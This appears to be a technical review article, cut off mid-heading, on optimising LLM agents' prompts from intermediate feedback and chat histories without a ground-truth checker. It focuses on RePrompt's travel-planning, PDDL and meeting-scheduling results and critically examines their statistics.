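# Optimising the prompts of LLM agents from intermediate feedback and chat histories, without a ground-truth checker

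## What a checker does in prompt optimisation, and what is missing without one

Prompt optimisation means automatically rewriting a prompt, the instructions given to a large language model (LLM). People usually write prompts by hand and adjust them by trial and error. Since about 2022, researchers have used LLMs to do this instead.

LLM agents depend heavily on such instructions. An agent works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or conversing with a user, and one prompt may govern all the steps. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Developers can improve an agent by retraining the model or changing the scaffold, and changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo.

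A user might ask a trip-planning agent for five days in two cities for a family of four, on a fixed budget, in rooms that allow pets. The agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes a day-by-day plan. Its prompt contains a task description, step-by-step instructions (find transport first, then lodging, then add up the cost), perhaps an example or two, and a required output format. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test for such agents, with 1,225 requests and six search tools over nearly four million records. It includes a checker, meaning something that reliably separates right outputs from wrong ones. The checker is a script that tests each finished plan against eight commonsense rules (such as no restaurant twice and no flight in the middle of a road trip) and against the user's demands on budget, rooms, food and transport. A plan passes only if it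 meets all of them.

Most methods of prompt optimisation assume a ground-truth checker, but a company that deploys an LLM travel agent for customers will rarely have one.

### ReAct and Reflexion

Many agents run on two techniques from 2022 and 2023, and both leave behind the written record that prompt optimisers later use.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) interleaves reasoning with action. The model can produce actions, such as a search, which return an observation, and free text, which the paper calls thoughts. This extends the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and only adds to the context from which the model generates its next step. For example, the travel agent might search for flights from Seattle to San Francisco, find none, write down that the route needs a car or a different city, and search again.

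ReAct's measured gains were mixed. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same agent without thoughts and 29.4% for a model that reasoned step by step but could not look anything up. Among the failures they examined by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only model's and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions, caused 47% of ReAct's failures.

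ReAct did much better on AlfWorld, a text-based household game, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance there to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task. It finds no benefit from interleaving reasoning with actions. This matters for editing prompts because a gain that seems to come from a better instruction may come from a better-matched example.

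*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds further attempts. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model uses the record and the score to write a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor then tries again with up to three of its most recent reflections in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts the result.

The evaluator used different information in different experiments. AlfWorld signals only that a task is complete, so the agent reflected according to a rule of thumb, after the same action had produced the same response more than three times or after more than 30 actions. With that rule, it finished 130 of 134 tasks. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the reference answer between attempts, so a ground-truth checker decided whether the agent got another try. This is a large help that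 an agent in ordinary use lacks.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still combines a ReAct actor with Reflexion's evaluator and a memory of at most three reflections. These reflections mainly help with repeated attempts at one task, whereas prompt optimisation writes the lessons into the instructions, which then apply to every later task.

### The loop, and three jobs for a checker

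Nearly all the methods share one loop. Software runs the agent on some tasks with the current prompt, collects feedback on those runs, and passes the runs and feedback to an optimiser model, the language model that rewrites the prompt. The software then usually tests the new prompt and either keeps it or goes back to the old one. One round of this loop is an epoch. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) distinguishes three sources of feedback: language models, people and measured performance.

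A checker can do three separate jobs in the loop. The first is diagnosis, or showing what went wrong. If the travel script flags a plan that costs $2,300 against a budget of $1,900, the optimiser model can add a step to the prompt telling the agent to total the transport and lodging before choosing restaurants.

Selection means choosing which prompt to keep. If a checker accepts seven plans from the old instructions on 20 trial trips and nine from the new ones, the developer keeps the new ones. Without the checker's verdicts, the developer has no counts to compare, only two sets of instructions that both look sensible.

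Then somebody has to decide when to stop the search. If three more rewrites each yield nine or fewer acceptable plans, further epochs would probably waste money.

*Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), a study of role-playing agents, uses reference answers for more than one of these jobs. An evaluator compares each response with the ground truth, a model turns a sample of successes and failures into written advice, and an optimiser model revises the prompt. This loop runs up to ten times, stopping earlier if performance levels off. The study also tested giving the prompt to Claude Sonnet 4 with only the instruction to improve it. This uses no runs or feedback, so it is a sensible baseline for methods meant to learn from feedback.

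### Scored optimisation, from APE to GEPA

The early methods used the checker mostly for selection. APE (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*) has a model propose instructions from a handful of inputs and answers, scores each proposal on labelled examples and keeps the highest-scoring one. OPRO (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models as Optimizers*) also shows the optimiser model its earlier prompts with their accuracies, so that it can build on the better ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, OPRO found the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". The optimiser model also sees a few sample tasks, but not the mistakes that lowered each prompt's accuracy. ProTeGi and TextGrad, which treat written criticism as a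 gradient, show the optimiser those mistakes, and GEPA adds a broader search.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem as follows: choose the prompts Π that maximise E[μ(Φ(x; Π), m)], using at most B runs. Here Φ is the agent, x a task and μ a score between 0 and 1, while m stands for whatever the scorer needs, such as a reference answer, a rubric or a set of unit tests. The checker is therefore part of the definition of the problem. GEPA starts with the original prompt as the only member of a pool of candidates and repeats these steps:

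1. Draw a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks (three in the published experiments) and record the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any feedback text, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give this record to a reflection model, which looks for the causes of success and failure and rewrites the instructions of one component of the system.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score has risen.
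5. Score a surviving version on the whole validation set, a group of tasks that never supply material for the edits, and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The draw in step 1 favours variety. Suppose prompt A produces good plans for the first three trips in a validation set of four, and prompt B only for the last. A method that always rewrites the current best prompt would only ever rewrite A. GEPA keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one task, drops any that another candidate dominates, and draws among the rest in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. It would pick A three times in four and B once in four, so later prompts could still build on what B gets right about the last trip. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the score by an average of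 12.4 points over the original prompt, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best candidate. Over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad and 5.6 for MIPROv2, an optimiser that tunes instructions and examples together.

These gains depended on many checker verdicts. GEPA's budgets on Qwen3 8B ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs per benchmark, but it needed only 79 to 737 runs on training tasks to reach its best performance. Most of the budget went to validation, which produced scores for selecting prompts but no feedback for editing them. Diagnosis also used ground truth, sometimes directly. On HotpotQA and on HoVer, a fact-verification benchmark, the feedback text listed the correct documents the system had yet to find, which gives an optimiser model much more information than an error message would.

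The three-task test cannot replace validation. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that a new prompt can pass the test and still do no better than its parent on the full validation set, since a revision that fixes the sampled errors may weaken behaviour that was already correct. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reduces the amount of validation by building the whole pool of prompts first, freezing them, and then choosing which to score. It still selects the prompt with the highest measured validation score.

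*Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) drops both the pool and the validation set. Its method, ReAPO, is a single ReAct agent that examines up to 15 of the worst-scoring tasks and rewrites the prompt. It goes back to the previous best prompt if the training score falls, unless the drop is small and looks like noise. ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of six benchmarks with two to seven times fewer runs. The paper's repeated measurements also illustrate that a lucky prompt can win when there are few tasks, even with a perfect checker. With GPT-5 as the optimiser model, GEPA averaged 44.7% over five runs on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.7 to 50.7.

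| Method | Diagnosis | Selection | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE, Zhou and colleagues | None: the model sees sample answers but no failures | Score on labelled examples | One round of proposals by default |
| OPRO, Yang and colleagues | Accuracies of earlier prompts | Accuracy on training examples | No better score, or a step limit |
| GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues | Scores and feedback text, at times with the missing documents | Small-batch test, then validation score | Budget of runs |
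| ReAPO, Dumitrescu and colleagues | Worst-scoring tasks and their criteria | Training score | Budget of rounds |

A method that works without a checker must fill these columns with something else. The question for each such method below is which of the three jobs still relied on ground truth, regardless of its name or abstract.

### Four situations that all go by the name "no checker"

Some tasks have no right answer. Two very different plans might suit a traveller who wants a restful weekend equally well, and some of the traveller's preferences may surface only in conversation. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) introduces a travel benchmark that includes tasks in which the agent has to draw out such implicit preferences over several turns. A user or a judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs) can still prefer one plan to another, so selection remains possible in principle,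 but it is based on taste or satisfaction, not correctness.

In other cases a checker exists but costs too much to run often. *REPROMPT* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024), which rewrites an agent's steps based on its chat histories, cites physics and chemistry, where judging an output takes extensive specialist knowledge. At ten minutes of a specialist's time per verdict, the 7,051 runs in GEPA's largest budget would take about 1,175 hours. A few dozen verdicts may be affordable and can be very useful for diagnosis, but they are seldom enough to rank many similar prompts.

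Feedback may also be accurate but partial. A search tool may correctly report that there are no flights between two cities, and a Python error message may be accurate, but neither shows whether the finished plan fits the budget. Similarly, an agent can confirm that a meeting schedule works without being able to tell whether more meetings could have fit. Partial feedback helps diagnose problems but is a poor basis for choosing between prompts, because a prompt that leads to fewer error messages might be better or might only lead the agent to attempt less.

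In the remaining case, which is very common in public chat assistants, the only evidence of success is the model's own opinion. People ask for a plan, perhaps correct a detail, and often leave without making clear whether the response satisfied them, as Chen and colleagues observe of ChatGPT's custom assistants. A user who went on to book the trip and a user who gave up in annoyance can leave identical chat histories. Nobody records the outcome, so a language model has to guess from the transcript whether the run succeeded. Without other evidence, diagnosis, selection and stopping all depend on that guess. If the same model wrote the plan, it may well miss in review a mistake it missed during planning, such as a flight number on the wrong leg.

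## Rewriting the steps of a prompt from batches of chat histories

Chen and colleagues designed RePrompt for tasks without a usable checker. It runs the agent on a batch of tasks, asks a language model which single problem stands out in the chat histories, and has an optimiser model add an instruction about that problem to the agent's prompt. The loop never requires a verdict on a finished output. In the largest experiment, on travel planning, the edited prompt made the agent deliver a plan far more often. It is much less certain that the agent produced more correct plans, because the gain was two tasks out of 180.

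### The algorithm

Chen and colleagues model the procedure on the training of a neural network, with the prompt in place of the network's parameters. Each round has four stages:

1. The agent, which they call the actor, works through a batch of training tasks with its current prompt. It needs feedback along the way, for instance ReAct's observations, Reflexion's reflections or an expert's comments, but the method sets no minimum accuracy for that feedback.
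2. Another language model, the summariser, reads all the chat histories in the batch and names one focus point.
3. An optimiser model rewrites the prompt to deal with the focus point.
4. The new prompt replaces the old one, and the next round starts.

The rounds continue until the prompt stops changing. The agent then uses the final prompt on new tasks, and its developer can drop the source of feedback if it is expensive.

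The summariser's instructions, printed in the appendix, allow three kinds of answer. The summariser can name the one main reason for the failures that prolonged the runs. It can pick out a thought that clearly helped the agent, leaving out details such as concrete numbers. Or it can conclude that the errors have nothing in common, in which case the optimiser model returns the prompt unchanged. The summariser should report only reasons that appear in the histories and not infer deeper causes, since a model that is bad at the task might invent them. Summarising a whole batch keeps one odd task from changing instructions that every later task will use.

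The optimiser model must follow two rules. Its change should help with every task the agent may face, so it should leave out details specific to one scenario. The new instruction should also, if possible, make the agent check whether the problem arises in the current task. For example, an agent that often overspends should first estimate the cost of a typical plan and prioritise the budget only if the estimate exceeds it.

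The optimiser model works in five steps. It proposes several solutions, compares them with the rules, and chooses one without scoring any of them numerically. It then goes through the prompt's existing steps to decide whether to insert the solution between them as a new step or replace one of them with it as a more specific version. Finally, it writes out the whole prompt.

The software rewrites only the step-by-step instructions and leaves the task description, output format and examples unchanged. Chen and colleagues found it extremely difficult to update the examples so that they followed the new steps perfectly, and they saw no harm in leaving them as they were. If a prompt has no steps, the software adds two, one to analyse the problem briefly and one to give the solution. In a ReAct agent, the edits tend to go into the description of the thinking phase, while other prompts gain more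 and more separate steps.

RePrompt uses the summariser for diagnosis, one of the three jobs a checker can do, but it has no selection step. Every new prompt replaces the last one, whether or not it is better. The stopping rule only detects that the optimiser model has nothing more to add, which could happen with a good prompt or a bad one.

The printed instructions for the optimiser model also contain something that did not come from any chat history. Chen and colleagues wrote in a few ready-made solutions:

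- If the agent misses details, a sentence-by-sentence check beforehand could help.
- If it fails to meet a requirement, it could analyse that requirement first or keep it in mind throughout.
- If the focus point is already a thought, the agent should check whether the thought still works in the scenario at hand.

Chen and colleagues say that the optimiser model could discover these over several rounds, and that supplying them saves rounds. They may be right, but they did not test the method without supplying them, so it is unclear how much of any gain comes from the histories and how much from the advice of experienced prompt writers.

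### One edit worked through: the travel budget

Xie and colleagues print the prompt that their Reflexion agent uses for TravelPlanner, which tells the agent to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought, according to the prompt, "involves reasoning about the current situation". For its action, the agent can either ask for the cost of one complete day or submit the finished plan. The user's budget covers the whole trip, so the agent has to add up the daily costs itself.

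Suppose that in a batch of ten trips the agent keeps choosing a pleasant hotel on day one and finding on day four that the money has run out. Each history contains several rounds of replanning, and the summariser's output lists the budget as the main reason for the long runs. The optimiser model could tell the agent to recheck the total after every day, to start with the cheapest hotel, or to divide the budget before planning. Starting with the cheapest hotel would suit only some users. Dividing the budget works for any trip, and it closely resembles the ready-made advice to analyse a requirement first.

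The actual edit after one epoch was of this last kind. Chen and colleagues show that the optimiser model added a sentence telling the agent to break the budget down into transport, meals, attractions and accommodation before it starts. It also added the words "and specifically the budget constraints" to the description of a thought. For a family with $1,900, the agent might now set aside $800 for transport, $600 for rooms and $500 for food, and notice at once that a $900 flight is too expensive. The attractions category is of little use, because the fields that Xie and colleagues list for attractions do not include a price.

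This edit did not change the final pass rate. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent had often identified the budget by itself during its feedback loop, so the new sentence added little information.

After five epochs the prompt had a long new paragraph of instructions to do a preliminary budget analysis, compare transport options by cost, set spending limits for meals and accommodation, and make repeated adjustments to stay within budget. The sentence from the first epoch was still there, so the agent read twice that it should divide up the budget. RePrompt has no step for deleting instructions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that useless ones will make the prompt longer without improving results.

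### Writing formal planning rules

The clearest improvement came in a task with much better feedback than a travel agent gets. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes actions to planning software by their preconditions, which must hold before the action, and their effects, which hold after it. For example, to put a block on the table, a robot must be holding the block, and afterwards its hand is empty. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such rules from plain English descriptions. Graduate students who knew PDDL well then marked and corrected the errors.

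Chen and colleagues ran RePrompt for a single epoch, using the results and corrections for the 13 actions of one domain, Tyreworld, as the chat histories. The optimiser model added a short instruction for the agent to consider the implications of each action and identify any further preconditions before listing them. The researchers then tested the new prompt on Tyreworld and on two domains not used in the edit.

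In Household, which has 22 actions for a domestic robot, the errors fell from 52 to 23 and the number of faulty actions from 19 to 12. The single error in Logistics, which has six actions, disappeared. Tyreworld itself went from six errors to four, still spread over three actions. The new prompt introduced no new errors. Many of the remaining errors came from conditions that the description mentions in passing, such as that the robot should open the trash can, if it opens, before emptying a vacuum cleaner into it.

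This is good evidence that a general instruction can carry over to new domains, since the Household gain is large and Household supplied no training data. However, part of the improvement may come from a change of model. Guan and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023 with the GPT-4 of that time, whereas Chen and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo-1106-preview, a version from November 2023. Chen and colleagues appear to have taken the old results as their baseline without running the old prompt on the newer model. The error counts also depend somewhat on who does the counting, as Guan and colleagues reported four errors in Tyreworld, the same number that remained after RePrompt.

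The feedback also amounted to a checker's verdict. One expert comment in Guan and colleagues' study identifies an error and supplies the correction by pointing out that an item can no longer be picked up after the robot has mashed it. The PDDL experiment therefore shows that a few expert verdicts can help diagnose errors, since thirteen reviewed actions were enough for a useful edit. This is encouraging for fields where experts are expensive, but it offers little evidence about agents that receive no such verdicts.

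### Travel planning

TravelPlanner comes closer to the situation RePrompt was designed for. Chen and colleagues used the benchmark's simpler setting, in which the agent receives all the information it needs at the start and only has to plan. They ran RePrompt for five epochs on ten of the 180 validation tasks, with GPT-4-turbo in every role. The feedback came from the cost tool and the agent's reflections, and the benchmark's script scored plans only after the runs had ended.

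The other baseline, besides Reflexion, was *PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which searches a tree in which each node is a version of the prompt and each branch is an edit that responds to observed errors. From a prompt s, the search follows the edit a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s′)). Here Q is the average reward of the paths that began with that edit, N counts visits, s′ is the prompt that the edit produces, and c sets how strongly the search favours prompts it has seldom visited. The reward is the prompt's performance on labelled examples outside the training batch, so the method needs a checker throughout the search.

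To run PromptAgent without a ground-truth checker, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to judge whether each plan was correct. The judge was right 89% of the time, but fewer than 5% of the plans were correct, so rejecting every plan would have been right more than 95% of the time. PromptAgent was therefore compared with RePrompt without the reliable correctness signal it depends on. It also rewrote most of the prompt, after which the agent often failed to follow the required format. Even the cheaper "Lite" version cost about twice as much as RePrompt.

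The table gives the main rates as percentages of the 180 tasks, and two results that Xie and colleagues had already published for GPT-4-Turbo in the same setting. In direct prompting, the model writes the plan in one go, without a feedback loop.

| Agent | Delivers a plan | Meets all commonsense rules | Meets all the user's demands | Meets everything (final pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, Xie and colleagues | 100 | 17.2 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
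| Reflexion, Xie and colleagues | 80.6 | 6.1 | 40.0 | 3.3 |
| Reflexion, Chen and colleagues | 76.67 | 3.89 | 33.89 | 2.78 |
| PromptAgent with a judge | 94.44 | 3.89 | 30.22 | 2.11 |
| RePrompt, one epoch | 89.44 | 3.89 | 32.78 | 2.78 |
| RePrompt, five epochs | 99.44 | 6.11 | 25.56 | 3.89 |

The final pass rate rose from 2.78% to 3.89%, or from five plans to seven. If the true success rate had stayed at five in 180, an agent would still reach seven or more about one time in four by luck. Two of RePrompt's seven successes were among its ten training tasks, compared with one of Reflexion's five. On the 170 tasks that RePrompt had not seen, it therefore succeeded on five and Reflexion on four. Chen and colleagues argue that training on part of the evaluation set is harmless because no ground truth enters the histories. No answers leak, but a prompt can still adapt to the particular demands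 of ten trips.

RePrompt also reports the best of three trials for each result, and picking the best trial requires a checker. The 2.11% reported for PromptAgent doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 180. It would fit an average over five runs, but comparing that average with RePrompt's best result would favour RePrompt.

The increase in delivered plans, from 138 to 179, is far too large to be luck. An agent fails to deliver if it gets stuck in a loop or uses up its 30 steps, so the edited prompt evidently helped it finish. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say they changed the scoring code to accept some formats that used to crash it, and that this might raise delivery a little.

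Delivering more plans also explains most of the rise in the micro commonsense rate, the share of all rules that the plans satisfied, from 56.39% to 80.00%, because a missing plan fails all eight rules. The plans that the agent did deliver satisfied an average of about 5.9 rules before and 6.4 after, a much smaller gain.

For the user's demands, the micro rate, which is the share of individual demands met, rose from 37.39% to 48.81%. The macro rate, the share of plans that met every demand, fell from 33.89% to 25.56%, or from 61 plans to 46. A plan that respects the pets and the cuisine but exceeds the budget adds to the micro rate but not the macro rate, and the traveller still cannot use it. Every request in TravelPlanner includes a budget, so the fall in the macro rate is odd for a prompt whose new steps are nearly all about money. Chen and colleagues give no separate pass rate for the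 budget, which would have shown whether those steps worked.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement in commonsense mainly to one rule, that changes of city during the trip must be reasonable. They say the agent's first draft usually satisfies this rule, later rounds of feedback make the agent forget it, and RePrompt restored it by writing it into the prompt. The claim about first drafts is plausible, since direct prompting met the rule about 99% of the time in Xie and colleagues' tests. But the prompt that Chen and colleagues print for the fifth epoch contains no instruction about the order of cities, so the higher pass rate must have another cause, perhaps again that more runs reached the end.

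The comparison with direct prompting weakens the case for RePrompt most. Direct prompting passed eight tasks, one more than RePrompt, and met all the commonsense rules in 31 plans to RePrompt's 11. On this benchmark, the Reflexion loop made GPT-4-Turbo's plans worse in most respects, and RePrompt undid some of the harm. Without the checker, a developer could not have known that removing the loop worked at least as well.

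The feedback also limited what RePrompt could learn. The agent's only tool in this setting returned costs, so the histories contained plenty of evidence about money, but the tool's replies would not show whether a plan met a room's minimum number of nights. In Xie and colleagues' tests of direct prompting, plans met this requirement only 29 to 37% of the time, about as rarely as they met the budget. RePrompt's prompt never mentions the requirement. PromptAgent's prompt does, but its score was still low.

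### Meeting planning

For their third experiment, Chen and colleagues used a scheduling task from *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that puts all the relevant information into the prompt. The user spends a day in a city and wants to meet as many friends as possible, given when each friend is free and how long it takes to travel between neighbourhoods.

The agent was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. This chain of thought was the chat history, so the only feedback came from places where the model re-examined its own reasoning. RePrompt went through nine tasks five times, in batches of three. The number of correct schedules rose from 21 to 26 on the first 100 tasks of the benchmark.

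A gap of five tasks is smaller than one standard error (about six) at this sample size. The nine training tasks were also among the 100, and Chen and colleagues do not report results without them. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, converted each answer to the scoring script's format, which they say may have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

The final prompt shows where unchecked edits can lead. It tells the agent to group the friends into clusters and give each cluster points, for instance eight for being within ten minutes of a fixed commitment and two for being 21 to 30 minutes away. It then adds a density score, which is three times the number of friends divided by the cluster's radius in miles. The schedules in this benchmark contain only places, clock times and travel times in minutes, so the agent would have to guess the radius. The prompt also includes meal breaks and other fixed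 commitments, which are not part of the problem as Chen and colleagues describe it. The instructions sound methodical, and a developer who hadn't seen any evaluation scores could easily take them for an improvement. The model may have benefited from the advice to be systematic and ignored the rest.

### How many histories to read at once

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks on TravelPlanner. They kept the product of tasks and epochs at 50, so every setting used the same number of agent runs.

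| Training tasks | Epochs | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.89 |
| 25 | 2 | 2.00 |

With a batch of one task, RePrompt can't summarise across tasks and becomes an ordinary optimiser that reacts to one scenario at a time. A batch of 25 tasks has plenty of variety, but RePrompt then rewrites the prompt only twice and may return it before it has settled. Chen and colleagues conclude that the batch size has to balance variety against the number of epochs, as in gradient descent.

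That explanation fits the pattern of the results, although each difference again comes down to a few plans. Three of the five settings (one, two and 25 tasks) did worse than the 2.78% of the unedited Reflexion prompt, and nothing in the method would have revealed this. The headline result uses ten tasks, the best setting according to the ground-truth script. Chen and colleagues may not have chosen it by score, because the first version of the paper already reported it before the comparison was added. Someone applying RePrompt to a new problem without a checker would still have to guess how many tasks to use.

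Optimising a prompt without a checker also costs much less than finding out whether it worked. In that first version, Chen and colleagues put the cost of one Reflexion run over the 180 tasks at $300 to $800. At that price, the 50 single-task runs needed to optimise a prompt would cost roughly $80 to $220, while evaluating the five settings once each would cost $1,500 to $4,000.

### What went wrong

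Chen and colleagues report that the method's most common failure was an incomplete prompt. When the original was long, the optimiser model often returned a template with a placeholder where the examples should have been, despite explicit instructions to copy everything. PromptAgent had the same problem. Chen and colleagues used another language model to fill in the missing text.

Accidental changes to the output format were harder to notice. In the PDDL task, the optimiser model sometimes changed the heading "Preconditions" to "precondition", and the program that reads the agent's answers could no longer find it. Chen and colleagues had that program detect the fault and reran the optimisation step when it occurred, in fewer than 10% of cases. The method therefore does include a small amount of selection, because the software rejects a prompt when its outputs fail a test. The test covers only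 the format, and most deployed agents could have a similar one, since any program that reads an agent's output will fail when the format changes.

Other errors went unnoticed during optimisation. The agent kept putting flight numbers on the wrong leg of the journey, or used the same number for the outward and return flights. The feedback rarely mentioned these errors, so the summariser could not find them. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the summariser the details of each task, such as the list of available flights, to compare with the plan. A simple script could also make this comparison, and more reliably.

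Feedback can also be wrong. Reflexion sometimes gave useless or mistaken advice for reasons Chen and colleagues could not identify, and they recommend rerunning the baseline to check that the reflections are sound. If the same bad advice appears in many histories, RePrompt will write it into the prompt. The method can also recommend tools that the agent does not have, and it can learn the peculiarities of its training tasks. Chen and colleagues expect it to fail for very general agents, such as one for solving any mathematical problem, because no single list of steps would suit all the tasks. An agent for school geometry would suit the method better.

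### Old models and later methods

Chen and colleagues posted the paper in June 2024 and revised it in February 2025, and the models they used are now far behind. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested newer models on the same meeting-planning task without any special prompt. GPT-5.4 solved 85.3% and Gemini-3-flash 84.4%, and they consider the benchmark saturated by such models. GPT-5-mini solved only 24%. A judge scored the schedules against reference answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable with DeepSeek-R1's 21 and 26 out of 100. Even so, changing the model clearly mattered far more than changing the steps. Smaller models may still benefit from better steps.

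*TravelEval* (2026), a newer travel-planning benchmark, finds that sophisticated prompting strategies bring only marginal improvements, so there is little reason to expect large gains from prompts alone. *TREK* (2026) cautions that a plan's score on TravelPlanner depends partly on GPT-4-Turbo, which has to convert the plan into a fixed structure before the scripts can check it. When pass rates are in the low single digits, a few conversion errors could change the ranking.

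Nobody appears to have published a replication of RePrompt or used it as a baseline. Later methods also learn from the record of a run, but usually with some form of score attached, as in ReAPO by Dumitrescu and colleagues. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to RePrompt in form. It improves a travel agent by adding text to the end of its instructions after each round, preferring small additions that do not contradict earlier ones, but its optimiser model receives a table of scores as well as the example runs.

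RePrompt updates the prompt only after a complete batch, so an agent that goes wrong early in a long task gets no benefit until later tasks. *SCOPE* (2025) updates the prompt during the run, so the agent can recover from a failure partway through. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) rewrites prompts from comments on individual turns of a conversation.

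## Feedback on single steps and turns

An agent's run may contain dozens or hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a single early decision can cause the failure. A verdict on the finished run does not show which decision was responsible. RePrompt has a language model read whole chat histories and name a problem. Other methods give the optimiser model comments on each step or turn.

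### What a final verdict hides

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much harder a task becomes when the request arrives in pieces. They split up requests with known answers and had a language model play a user who reveals at most one piece per turn. One request asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers one turn too early will give three hours instead of the correct five.

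Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when the models received the complete request at once to 65% when it was split across turns. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, and most of the loss came from a much wider gap between good and bad attempts. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a complete solution too early, and then rely on it too heavily when new information arrived. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) finds the same weakness in newer reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

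If a checker marks the snowball answer wrong, an optimiser model might well add an instruction about careful arithmetic, because the last turn contains a wrong number. It would be better to tell the agent to ask what else affects the supply of snowballs before it answers. That lesson comes from an earlier turn, when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

Developers who train a model's weights have the same problem. According to *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), a reward for the final outcome gives equal credit to a useful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, so it provides no signal if every attempt fails.

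### Assigning blame to one step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly which step to blame for a failed run. Replacing the action at step t of a failed run τ with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps and letting the later ones adjust, gives an altered run τ′. Step t is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the one blamed. The definition requires a checker to establish that the original run failed and that the altered run would have succeeded.

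The step that causes a failure often comes some way before the failure becomes visible. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two of the rankings at step 16, and the resulting count, which is wrong, appears at step 19. The method attributes the error to step 16, as the human annotators did.

People find it slow and difficult to identify which agent and step caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or roughly 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did much worse. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. These figures are averages over two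 settings, and in one of them the model also saw the correct answer to the task.

Newer models are better at this, though still not reliable. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the same kind of logs to two versions of GPT-5.6 and to Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The models found the decisive step in 43% to 52% of the short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. The long-log percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 logs, in which the worst model would have found the step in seven and the best in eleven. Rafi and Kim (2026), in *FALAT*, reached 46.0% on short logs and 29.1% on long ones by tracing how each step depends on earlier ones.

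A model's internal activations may also contain more information about the error than its answer does. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and it picked the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% at best from prompting the same model. But training such a classifier requires logs in which people have already marked the errors.

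Prompt edits do improve when they are better targeted. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo et al., 2026) optimises multi-agent systems in which each agent has its own prompt. After a failure, it adds a hint to one agent's prompt at a time, from the last agent to the first, and reruns the task each time. The optimiser model then edits the prompt of the agent whose hinted run succeeded. The hinted reruns found a repair for 186 of 244 failures across five benchmarks.

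Choosing the target this way raised the score, on its own, from 67.9 to 69.3 on HotpotQA and from 85.7 to 89.6 on PUPA, a benchmark about protecting private information. These gains are modest, and the second is not much larger than the standard errors of 1.7 and 1.9 points. The full method, which also gives the optimiser model the corrected output and groups similar advice, reached 73.9 and 95.2. But Chu and colleagues build the hint from the reference answer or the constraints the output must meet, so a developer without a checker could not use the method as it stands.

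### Feedback that gives a direction

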